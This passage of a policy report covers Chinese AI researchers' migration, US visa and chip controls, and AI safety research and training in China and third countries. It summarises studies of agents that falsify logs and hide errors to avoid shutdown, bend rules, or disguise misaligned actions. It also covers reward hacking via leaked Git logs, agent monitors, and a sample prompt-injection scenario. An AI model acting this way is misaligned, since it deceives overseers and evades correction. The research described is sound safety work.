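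In 2019, 56% of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China worked or studied in the US. Combining Ma and Yang's percentages with the Paulson Institute's gives a share of about 38% for 2022 and 25% for 2025. In The Economist's separate sample, the 2025 share was 22%. These estimates are rough, but the fall is much too large to be explained by rounding.

Chinese-origin researchers in the US fell from about 18 of every 100 NeurIPS authors in 2022 to about 14 in 2025. Everyone else in the US fell proportionally more, from about 29 to 20. This is why Ma and Yang found that Chinese-origin researchers make up a larger part of the US workforce than in 2022, even though these US-based researchers make up a smaller part of the conference.

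The number of AI researchers in China has grown very fast. Digital Science, a data firm, counts more active AI researchers there than in the US, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Economist reports that 47% of AI researchers in China are students, compared with about 30% in the West.

The latest US restrictions hardly affect any of these numbers. The deadline for NeurIPS 2025 papers was in May 2025, before the State Department announced its plan to revoke Chinese students' visas and before the $100,000 H-1B fee. Most of the Chinese authors in the US had chosen to go there years earlier. A more recent sign is the 21% fall in international applications to US doctoral programmes for 2026–27, which the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in December 2026. That figure covers all countries and subjects.

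### Studies that look for causes

Ma and Yang suggest two likely reasons why more researchers stay in China: jobs in the country's AI industry are easier to find, and visa rules make it harder for graduate students to enter the US. Their data cannot show how much of the change is due to each.

A rough calculation suggests that refusals under Proclamation 10043 explain only a small part of the drop in the share of Chinese-origin researchers going to the US, from 56% to about 25%. About 10% of the Chinese students who completed US doctorates in 2017 came from the 11 universities that the order is thought to target. If the US had shut out all of them and nobody else, the share would have dropped to around 50%. The calculation could understate the effect on AI, because several of the 11 universities are strong in computing. It also leaves out people from other universities whom the order deterred.

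Better evidence comes from studies with a comparison group. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publication records to compare the choices of ethnically Chinese science students with those of other students as US-China tensions grew between 2016 and 2019. The ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral programme, so if 50 out of 100 would previously have gone, about 42 went during this period. Those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay in the US after graduating.

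In both cases, the students became more likely to go to another English-speaking country. Better universities and jobs in China would not by themselves explain a shift to Canada or Australia, which suggests that something about the US deterred them.

The method is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and it cannot separate the effect of visa delays from those of the trade war, hostile politics or fear of prosecution. "Ethnically Chinese" also includes people who are not Chinese citizens. The data end before Proclamation 10043, the pandemic and the chip controls, and they cover science in general. But as in the AI figures, the effect is larger on arrivals than on departures.

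Other researchers have studied investigations of scientists already in the US. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Its cases against academics often concerned undisclosed links to China, and several collapsed. From 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also pressed universities to investigate scientists' foreign ties.

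The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reported in 2024 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the US rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that about two thirds of those who left went to China. The number of Chinese-born scientists in the country had been growing, so departures would probably have risen anyway, and the pandemic began little more than a year after the programme did. The investigations may have contributed to the increase, but a before-and-after comparison does not show by how much.

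*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design. It uses the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China with those who had collaborated with researchers elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the comparison group, especially in fields that relied heavily on NIH money. The paper also reports some signs of migration. But its main result is about how much scientists publish, and a life scientist who depends on federal grants is in a different position from an AI researcher with offers from several companies.

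Surveys show more directly how people feel, but not what they go on to do. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group of other scientists.

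A 2021 survey by the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation, compared Chinese scientists with other scientists. Sheehan and Zhuang note that 42% of the Chinese respondents felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9% of the others. Among respondents who were not US citizens, 42% of the Chinese scientists said that the investigations had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7% of the others. The gap is large, but "affected" could mean anything from a passing worry to accepting a job in China.

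Far fewer researchers leave than think about leaving. Of Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 AI researchers, 87 remained. If 61% had thought about leaving and done so, only 39 would have remained.

Visa limits can also lead American companies to move research jobs abroad. Burke cites research showing that multinationals do this when they cannot get enough skilled foreign staff in the US, and that China has been a popular destination. A researcher who cannot enter the US may still be able to work for an American company. This is little help to someone who wants to work on safety at Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither offers even its models in mainland China.

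### Whether chip controls move researchers

Some people predict that the chip controls will lead researchers who cannot get enough compute in China to leave for places where they can. Others expect them to stay, because Chinese companies and government programmes offer good jobs and money, partly in response to the controls.

The first prediction is plausible. Sheehan and Zhuang list access to the best chips among the main American advantages, and anyone who wants to run very large experiments has a reason to work where the chips are. The technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models complained about how little compute his team had left for research, which is the kind of frustration that makes people change jobs. He resigned in March 2026, but one resignation does not show that scarce compute sends researchers abroad. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) lists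 export controls among the things that now make career decisions more uncertain, but does not measure whether they push people towards China or away from it.

There is more evidence for people staying. Ma told reporters that China had built a "formidable" AI industry through companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The Economist describes a state programme called the Qiming Plan, which offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous grants and help with housing. Early-career researchers who had moved back told the magazine that jobs, interesting work and family outweighed the long hours and fierce competition.

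Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Science*, studied such offers under an older state programme, Young Thousand Talents. They compared young scientists who returned under the programme with similar scientists who stayed abroad. The returnees published more papers as heads of their own groups, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The programme attracted very good scientists but generally not the very best. The study covers many fields and does not show how many would have returned without the offer.

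These data don't isolate the effect of chip controls, but the share of Chinese-origin authors working in China was already rising before the controls began. It rose 20 points in three years, from 37% in 2019 to 57% at NeurIPS 2022. Authors submitted their papers for that conference in May 2022, five months before the first broad chip controls. Over the next three years, under the controls, the share rose another 12 points.

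Researchers were choosing China in growing numbers before chips became scarce, and US export controls did not reverse this. The rise has slowed since 2022, perhaps because a shortage of compute pushed some people out. It might equally have slowed because the end of China's pandemic travel limits let people leave again, or because most of those who were easily persuaded to stay had already done so. The ChatGPT boom also raised demand for AI researchers in both China and the United States.

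A more convincing test would compare researchers who need a lot of compute with those who need little. If the controls drive people abroad, specialists in training large models should have become more likely to leave China after October 2022 than theorists at the same universities. The conference counts above do not include this comparison. Exit approval could bias such a comparison, because the people who train the largest models are among those most likely to need permission to travel.

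Johnston and Zegart argue, based on data about DeepSeek's staff, that the US cannot close its talent gap through visa curbs or export controls alone, because China now produces leading researchers who have never been abroad (reported in Hsiao, 2026, *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*). Their data support the claim that China can train such researchers at home, but do not show what those researchers would have done with more chips or easier visas.

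The chip controls appear to have little influence on where Chinese AI researchers live, compared with jobs, family and visas. This judgement is based on timing and interviews, and a good comparison of the kind described above could overturn it.

### What this implies for safety researchers

None of these samples has a separate count of safety researchers. If 2% of leading AI researchers worked mainly on safety, Sheehan and Zhuang's group of 100 would contain two of them, and one person's move to Beijing would cut the safety stay rate from 100% to 50%. Ma and Yang's sample would contain about 200 from all countries, enough for a rough count but too few to track small yearly changes.

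Counts based on conference papers probably miss a larger share of safety research than of research in most other AI fields. AI governance researchers rarely publish at NeurIPS, and AI companies often publish safety results on their own websites. People who have just finished a safety programme may not have published yet.

Given those limits, it is reasonable to expect Chinese safety researchers who already hold US doctorates to stay at high rates. They have the same skills as the people in Sheehan and Zhuang's study, and the best-known safety employers are in the US and Britain. China's AI industry may also attract them less, since the jobs Ma describes are mostly for people who build and sell models. But chip scarcity gives safety researchers less reason to leave China than it gives specialists in large-scale training, because many safety experiments need only one server.

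The fall in arrivals is a bigger concern for AI safety than departures. Chinese citizens already at American universities have the easiest access to safety programmes in Berkeley, and a student who begins a doctorate in 2026 might apply to one in 2029 or 2030. If fewer students come now, applications to these programmes will drop only several years later, and by then more of China's potential safety researchers will have trained entirely in China.

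Researchers could check much of this with existing records. Authors choose a subject area when they submit a paper to NeurIPS, so researchers could sort Ma and Yang's career histories by whether each person's paper was related to safety. Even a small sample would show whether Chinese-origin safety researchers are more or less likely to work in the US than colleagues who build models.

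## Safety research and training inside China

Chinese students can now train in AI safety at home, without a US visa or exit approval. Groups at Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and other universities publish on deception, misuse and the control of AI agents, and state-backed institutes test models for dangerous abilities. Finding work afterwards is harder, because few organisations in China pay people to do this research full-time. Much of the paid work described as safety consists of preventing models from producing content the government forbids.

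### Who does safety research

| Institution | Main safety work | Who pays | Openings for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Papers on alignment, attacks, defences and evaluation | Universities, state grants, company partners | Master's and doctoral places |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Risk tests, safeguards, interpretability | Mainly the state | Internships, joint doctorates, jobs |
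| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Beijing AI Safety Institute | Conferences, security tools, policy work | Mainly public money | Some internships and jobs |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | International meetings | Its member institutions | None of its own |
| CAICT, a state think tank | Testing and standards | The industry ministry and clients | Jobs |
| Company safety teams | Tests and safeguards for the company's models | The company | Internships and a few jobs |
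| Concordia AI | Reports, risk monitoring, conferences | Private sources | A few jobs |

Most of the main safety research groups are at universities. Huang Minlie leads one at Tsinghua, and Yang Yaodong at Peking University has worked on ways to correct a strong model with a weaker one, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Some of the state grants open to such groups are small. In 2023 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, offered 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) to each of six projects on large models. Two of the six topics applicants could choose from, alignment and automated evaluation, bore directly on safety. Each grant was about three times the compute budget of a single MATS fellow. Safety researchers can also apply for larger general AI grants. There appears to be no published total for state spending on safety research.

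The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's latest count, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that developers should not accept. Elmgren, Singer and Guest note in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) that the laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute. They still considered risk evaluation far less developed in China than in Britain and the United States.

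The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brings researchers and companies together and builds models. Elmgren and colleagues expect its place on the US Entity List to discourage foreign partners from even lawful contact. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China.

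The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began in February 2025, is China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Its Chinese name means "network", and unlike the British institute it is made up of existing institutions, such as Tsinghua, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In October 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, so a graduate who wanted to work on safety had to apply to one of its members. It mostly represented China in international discussions. It also hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

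Concordia AI is a small social enterprise in Beijing, outside the government and the universities. It is influential partly because it collects information that nobody else does, including the paper counts. In spring 2026 it joined a national standards group on AI safety and was about to hire seven people.

### Counting the papers

Chinese research on frontier safety appears to have grown nearly tenfold since 2023, based on Concordia AI's counts. The first two figures come from the 2024 edition of its report, and the other two come from the July 2026 edition, as reported by EconoTimes.

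| Period | Frontier safety papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 on average |
| The following six months | Nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Output nearly quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026, growing about 85% a year. Single months can be misleading because many researchers post papers around conference deadlines, but the size of Concordia's database also fits a steady climb. It held over 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The first two rows of the table account for about 130 of them, which leaves some 570 for the next 19 months, or 30 a month.

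Concordia counts a paper only if Chinese authors contributed substantially and it studies a frontier model. In the 2024 edition, frontier models were mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for science. Concordia left out safety research on smaller models, military AI, and the protection of data, model parameters and buildings. The exclusion of smaller models affects interpretability most. The 2024 count included few papers in that field, partly because researchers often studied models too small to qualify.

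The same rule may exaggerate the growth. In 2024 Concordia classed Meta's Llama 2 as a frontier model and the older GPT-3 as below the frontier. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion parameters, and a student can now run a better model of that size on a gaming graphics card. If Concordia has kept its old threshold, some of the added papers come from people who have switched from older small models to newer ones since 2023. AI research in China also grew very fast over these years, and the counts don't show whether safety's share of it rose.

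Concordia also counts research groups. In 2024, a group qualified if at least one member had been among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers. Senior researchers are usually listed last, so the count roughly indicates how many places have an experienced supervisor. There were 11 such groups in 2024 and 28 in the 2026 edition, 20 of them at universities.

Neither count measures how many people work in the field, because a group can have one member who works on safety or thirty. A "Chinese" group is also not always in China. The people who did the relevant work at ByteDance Research in 2024 were based in the United States. Both counts also leave out safety work that companies don't publish.

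### Three papers on AI agents

Many recent Chinese papers deal with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Concordia AI summarised several of them in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The work looks much like safety research in Berkeley or London.

In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile put agents in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models tested had rates of misaligned behaviour above 65%. The main triggers were signs that someone might shut the agent down, which led it to falsify logs and hide errors to keep running, and serving a particular person or organisation, which led it to bend rules on their behalf at the expense of everyone else's safety. More reasoning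 ability did not solve the problem, because the models deceived less but broke rules more openly and justified doing so.

The researchers chose dilemmas with no legitimate way to complete the task, so the 65% measures how often a model put the task first when it had to choose, not how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The figure is still useful to anyone who plans to let an agent work unsupervised.

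Testing finished models takes little compute. If ten models with 70 billion parameters each produced 20 million tokens, the same amount per model as in a repeat of the *Assistant Axis* study, the test would take about 160 H100-hours and cost around $500. The real experiment may have been several times larger, but most university groups could still afford it. Visas are a bigger problem for this team. Their university is one of the 11 that Proclamation 10043 probably targets, so a student who worked on the paper could have trouble getting a J-1 visa to continue the research in Berkeley.

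The second paper, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presents a monitor for agents called AgentDoG. Like a simple monitor, it labels an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe, but it also identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. This is more useful to a developer than a warning alone. If an agent read a web page with hidden instructions and then emailed a customer list to a stranger, the page would be the source of the risk, obeying the instructions would be the failure, and the leak would be the harm.

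The laboratory built its AgentDoG monitors on Qwen and Llama models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and released them with a benchmark. The benchmark contains 500 human-checked records of agents at work and covers about 1,575 tools. The researchers report that AgentDoG diagnosed failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both far larger models. The same team built the monitors and the benchmark, so confirmation from outside the laboratory would make this result more convincing.

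Training a monitor of this size takes little compute. If the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version on a billion tokens, they needed about 4.8 × 10^19 operations. At 40% of peak speed, that takes 34 hours on one H100 or a little over a day on eight H20s. The trained monitor fits on a gaming graphics card.

At Fudan University, a team around Yang Min, the dean of computer science, built AutoControl Arena, a system that creates realistic settings for tests of this kind, such as a company with files, emails and colleagues. Building a setting by hand is slow. A language model can generate one in minutes, but its output may still include a file that the agent deleted three steps earlier. AutoControl Arena therefore runs files, databases and tool outputs as real Python code, which keeps them consistent, and uses a language model to write the dialogue and other flexible parts.

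The Fudan researchers found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones sometimes disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour, which a person reading the agent's records could easily miss. Most of the cost of such a study is for running language models. Automatically generated environments also save a small group engineering time, although the test is only as varied as the situations the language model can produce.

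### CAICT's tests and Concordia's risk monitor

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since 2024. Companies register their models for CAICT to test, and participants can receive certificates. In July 2025 it published ratings for nine models from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, apparently all judged on writing code. Of the 15, it rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, so outsiders often can't tell which company has a problem or repeat the test.

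In February 2026 CAICT widened the benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It planned to test only some of these in the first half of the year, and *AI Safety in China #26* said it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. The first results of the year were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

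Concordia AI names the models it tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It runs public tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards on Chinese and foreign models, and combines the scores in a risk index. The tests cover loss of control and misuse, such as cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026 and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

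An index of this kind rises when models become more capable, even if they refuse exactly as many dangerous requests as before, and a new version of the platform may also score models differently. A rise therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers became careless. The platform also helps students learning the field in China, because they can compare a new safeguard with existing measurements.

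### How a student gets in

Students in China usually enter the field through a supervisor. When applying for a master's or doctorate, they typically approach a professor whose work interests them, and that professor's group largely determines what they study. Most of the 11 groups in the 2024 count were in Beijing or Shanghai. Teams in Tianjin, Hangzhou and Hefei have also published on safety, but a student elsewhere may well have nobody nearby to supervise a safety thesis.

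Researchers can also get into safety work through joint projects with companies and state laboratories. Concordia's list of papers from early 2026 includes one from Tsinghua and Tencent, another from Zhejiang University, Sun Yat-sen University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a third from the same laboratory and ByteDance. Student interns often do much of the work on such papers, although an author list does not show who was an intern. An internship gives a student access to a larger computing cluster and to people who might later offer a job.

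China also has short courses in AI safety. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) describe their group as one of the largest AI safety communities in China and say that employees of AI companies often take its courses. Such courses can teach engineers the basics of alignment, but they do not replace months of research with a mentor.

No programme inside China appears to offer short, funded research training like that of MATS, so people train under doctoral supervisors instead. This suits people in their early twenties who want a doctorate anyway, but is much harder for a 30-year-old engineer, who could try safety research for 12 weeks at MATS but would have to commit to about four years at a Chinese university.

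Graduates can apply to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, a company or one of the small organisations. Private testing firms also hire, including RealAI, which sells companies tests of how well their models resist attack and publishes its own safety research. In April 2026 the government told universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start (*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). This could create jobs for people with a background in law or philosophy, though they would be reviewing projects rather than doing research.

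### Posts and the money for them

People building the AI safety field in China complain mainly about a lack of money and full-time posts. According to EconoTimes, Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argued in October 2026 that independent safety researchers there have "basically no money" and few established jobs. CMLKevin and Sun write that safety talent and resources are "sorely lacking", especially while companies are training their models.

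CMLKevin and Sun estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. For nine companies, that would be 45 to 90 people, while MATS alone trains about 110 fellows a year. The estimate comes from conversations with employees. CMLKevin and Sun were asking readers for donations and research partners when they published it, so they had some reason to stress the shortage. The estimate also seems to leave out the much larger teams that filter content. Even three times as many people would be a small number for an industry that releases hundreds of models.

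They say this is because project leads want senior researchers to work on making models more capable, and companies consider delays too damaging. They give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Xiaomi published the practice tasks for one of its MiMo models, and two thirds had leaks in their Git logs, which record earlier changes to the code. A model that finds the answer in a log can collect the reward without solving the problem, so the training teaches it to cheat. Checking and repairing the tasks takes staff time but hardly any compute, so better access to Nvidia chips would not fix the leaks.

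Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for specific models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch day (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). The percentage overstates the problem, because companies often release dozens of versions of a model and may test only the main one. They may also keep results private, as DeepSeek reportedly does with its tests for frontier risks.

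Foundations in the United States and Britain pay for much of the research that companies don't, but donors in China fund little of it. Chinese charities received an estimated 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, though EconoTimes points out that the figures don't show how much reached AI safety. Under China's law on foreign non-profits, a foreign foundation that wants to send stipends to researchers in Beijing has to register an office or run a temporary project through a Chinese partner, and the money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. An established university can arrange this, but graduates who want to start an independent research group probably can't.

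Mentors are also scarce, but the rise from 11 to 28 groups suggests that their number is growing. Academic credit seems to be less of a problem. Safety papers appear at the same conferences as other AI papers and count towards promotion in the same way. Eight of the 11 groups in 2024 had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who was among the most cited 2% in their field. China's science association stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers, but that affected all machine-learning research.

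Paid posts therefore look like the weakest part of the path into safety research. A good student can find a supervisor, publish and graduate, then find that Alibaba or Moonshot has a handful of safety jobs and many more for people who make models more capable. There seems to be no survey of how many Chinese safety graduates leave the field at this point. There are some signs of change. ByteDance had a new safety department by October 2026, according to Concordia AI. In a Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) argued that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

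### Severe risks and political control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A project on AI *anquan* may concern a model that deceives its users, a stolen database or a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen Square protests. This is one reason foreigners disagree about what Chinese safety research is for.

Some observers think people in China and the United States worry about the same dangers. *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the differences as "comparatively subtle". In the interview, Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, says Chinese researchers and companies think less about when human-level AI will arrive, or whether AI will rapidly improve itself, and more about useful applications.

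The papers support much of this view. Western alignment researchers commonly worry about agents that falsify logs to avoid a shutdown. Other Chinese teams have measured the risk that agents copy themselves and tried to make protein-design models safer (*AI Safety in China #23*). However, Concordia looks for papers on frontier risks, so its collection would contain many of them even if most Chinese research on *anquan* dealt with censorship. The papers show that a community with these concerns exists, but they are weak evidence of how large or influential it is in China.

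The opposite view is that political control comes first and shapes everything else. It has strong support in the rules that companies must follow. Before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a company has to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* sets out what this involves:

- a safety assessment of more than 100 pages
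- a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories of risk, which include violence and discrimination as well as political sensitivity
- a test with tens of thousands of questions, to check that the model refuses what it should without refusing ordinary requests

Corvino, who wrote the article, posed as a student founder and received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan for handling the paperwork. He found a real market for safety services, but it exists because of the filing rules. Regulators had rarely asked about weapons or misaligned models, and hardly reacted when leading Chinese companies did badly on tests of such risks.

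Security officials have similar priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He started with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) concludes that China has a community concerned with frontier risks, but that this community appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that wants the United States to win the technology race with China, but Chen's essay and the filing rules are public and support this conclusion.

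In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up a working group dedicated to the subject. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called at the first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The vice-chairs include one each from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national cybersecurity emergency team and CAICT. TC260's priorities for 2026 include agent safety and safeguards, data protection, and rules for human-like chatbots. Its 90-page report on agents lists 11 threats, most of them practical, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also proposes limits on how independently an agent may act.

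Other documents mention extreme risks but give them limited attention. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon (*AI Safety in China #24*). New guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. However, the internet regulator, which is responsible for censorship, flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology in September 2026, so it is no longer concerned only with content.

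Some projects also combine the two kinds of work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests whether a model avoids harm and whether it respects Chinese values such as harmony. ChinAI reports that CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found "sensitive" material in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and called this a new kind of content risk. A Western researcher might see the same finding as evidence that a model's reasoning can contain things its answer leaves out, which is a central problem in detecting deception.

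Each view is right about a different part of the field. University papers on agents deal with much the same problems as research abroad. Most of what companies have to do before they launch a product concerns political content, so most of the work they pay for probably does too. Readers can't tell from published work which subjects researchers avoided, for example whether models could persuade people to oppose the government.

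The difference matters most to newcomers when they look for a job. Some skills carry over, since the methods for tricking a chatbot into political criticism also work for tricking it into explaining how to make a nerve agent. But a tester who has spent two years on blocked terms may know a lot about attacks on models and nothing about interpretability. When that person applies to a mentor abroad, the title "AI safety engineer" on their CV will not show which kind of work they did.

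## Programmes in third countries and online

A Chinese researcher who can't get a US visa may be able to train in a third country or online. In 2026 Singapore gained a fellowship designed to bring Chinese and Western safety researchers together, and a programme in Cape Town took at least one fellow from China. Online programmes can take many more people, but they offer far fewer hours of research and rarely lead directly to a job.

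### The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) is a co-working and events space for people who work on AI safety. Its first fellowship ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026. SASH offered 5,000 Singapore dollars a month (nearly US$4,000), housing, travel, weekly mentoring, and up to US$30,000 of compute per project. At US$3 per H100-hour, that compute budget would pay for more than seven weeks of continuous use of an eight-chip server. MATS held its autumn cohort at almost the same time and paid slightly more, US$5,000 a month, but its compute budget was smaller, at US$8,000 a month or about US$18,000 in total.

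The fellowship differed from those in Berkeley and London in its mentors, who included researchers from Tsinghua, Fudan and Concordia AI, as well as from Oxford, the National University of Singapore and FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation. A reference from a Fudan professor may help a fellow find a post in Shanghai, but a selector in London would give more weight to one from an Oxford researcher. According to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, a listing on HeySuccess, the organisers wanted to build trusted relationships between researchers from "the East and the West". Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, advises them.

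In its announcement, SASH sets no nationality rule and asks for a record of strong technical work and for people who are comfortable working across cultures. The announcement doesn't mention visas. Chinese citizens can visit Singapore without a visa for 30 days, but the fellowship lasted 75 days, so a fellow from China would have needed a longer pass. Activate, which runs a fellowship in Singapore for scientists who start companies, has no nationality rule either, but it doesn't sponsor visas and expects fellows to obtain the right to work there themselves. If SASH did the same, some eligible Chinese applicants would have been unable to come.

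Applications closed on 10 July, which left just over ten weeks for selection, paperwork and travel. Fellows from China also had to be free to leave the country, and a leading company researcher might have needed exit approval.

The cohort finished on 4 December. SASH does not appear to have published the fellows' names, nationalities or results yet, so it is not known whether any Chinese citizens took part.

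### Working in Singapore

A Chinese fellow in Singapore can use some tools that US companies withhold from users in Shanghai. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer their models in Singapore, and Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned organisations does not cover a student who works through SASH. The fellow could test Claude for deception in Singapore, then lose access during a follow-up study after returning to China.

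Some fellows may be able to stay in Singapore. FAR.AI opened its first office outside the United States there in July 2026, according to the press release *FAR.AI 在新加坡设立首个国际办事处* (2026). AI Singapore's *AISG PhD Fellowship Programme* supports doctorates at four local universities for students of any nationality. It funds AI research in general, so a student would have to find a supervisor interested in safety. The programme could be one of the better options for a Beihang graduate, whom Proclamation 10043 probably bars from a US doctorate.

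*In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described Singapore as a "neutral hub" for AI safety. Neutrality makes it easier to hold meetings and recruit mentors from both sides, but Singapore has few safety employers compared with London or Berkeley.

### Hong Kong, Cape Town and other places

Hong Kong does not appear to have a similar fellowship. Its universities admit many doctoral students from the mainland, but studying there does little to help them avoid US restrictions. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export controls since 2020, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there.

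The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town, which ran from January to April 2026, is the clearest case of a third-country programme admitting someone from China. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems and people can work together without harmful conflict or collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists China among the eight countries the ten fellows came from. It does not specify how many came from each country, or whether the fellow or fellows from China were living there when they applied.

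The organisers of the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship pitched it partly as an option for researchers "facing restrictive visa requirements", according to Manifund's fundraising page *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. They accepted about one applicant in 100. With ten places, the fellowship could replace very few of the opportunities that people lose elsewhere.

It was also cheap, at about $20,500 per fellow. Stipends took 46% of that and compute only 2%, or $410, enough for several small interpretability experiments but not for training a sizeable model. The American cloud company Lambda also provided computing power. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights from anywhere in the world to people at any career stage.

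PIBBSS, which brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience, mathematics and philosophy into AI safety, chose Cape Town for a programme from November 2026 to February 2027. It planned to take about 20 people, mainly with doctoral or postdoctoral experience, and accepts applicants from all countries. It pays $3,000 a month and provides housing, a return flight and letters supporting short-term visa applications. Chinese citizens generally need a visa for South Africa, and the letters don't guarantee one.

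Some programmes exclude people in China through rules about where applicants live or study. ML4Good runs free training camps of a little over a week for people in or near the host region. In spring 2026 it held them in Europe, South Africa and Canada, but none in East Asia. The policy fellowship described in *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab* is only for Oxford graduate students, including Chinese doctoral students there, and researchers affiliated with the university.

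### What online programmes offer

Three online programmes cover different stages of training. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit in London, teaches the basics. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches beginners with research mentors. AI Safety Camp forms teams around projects that volunteers propose and lead.

| Programme | Format | Approximate time per participant |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's technical course | Reading and live discussion in groups of about eight | 30 hours |
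| SPAR | Research with a mentor for three months | 65 to 260 hours |
| AI Safety Camp | Team project for about 14 weeks | 140 hours |
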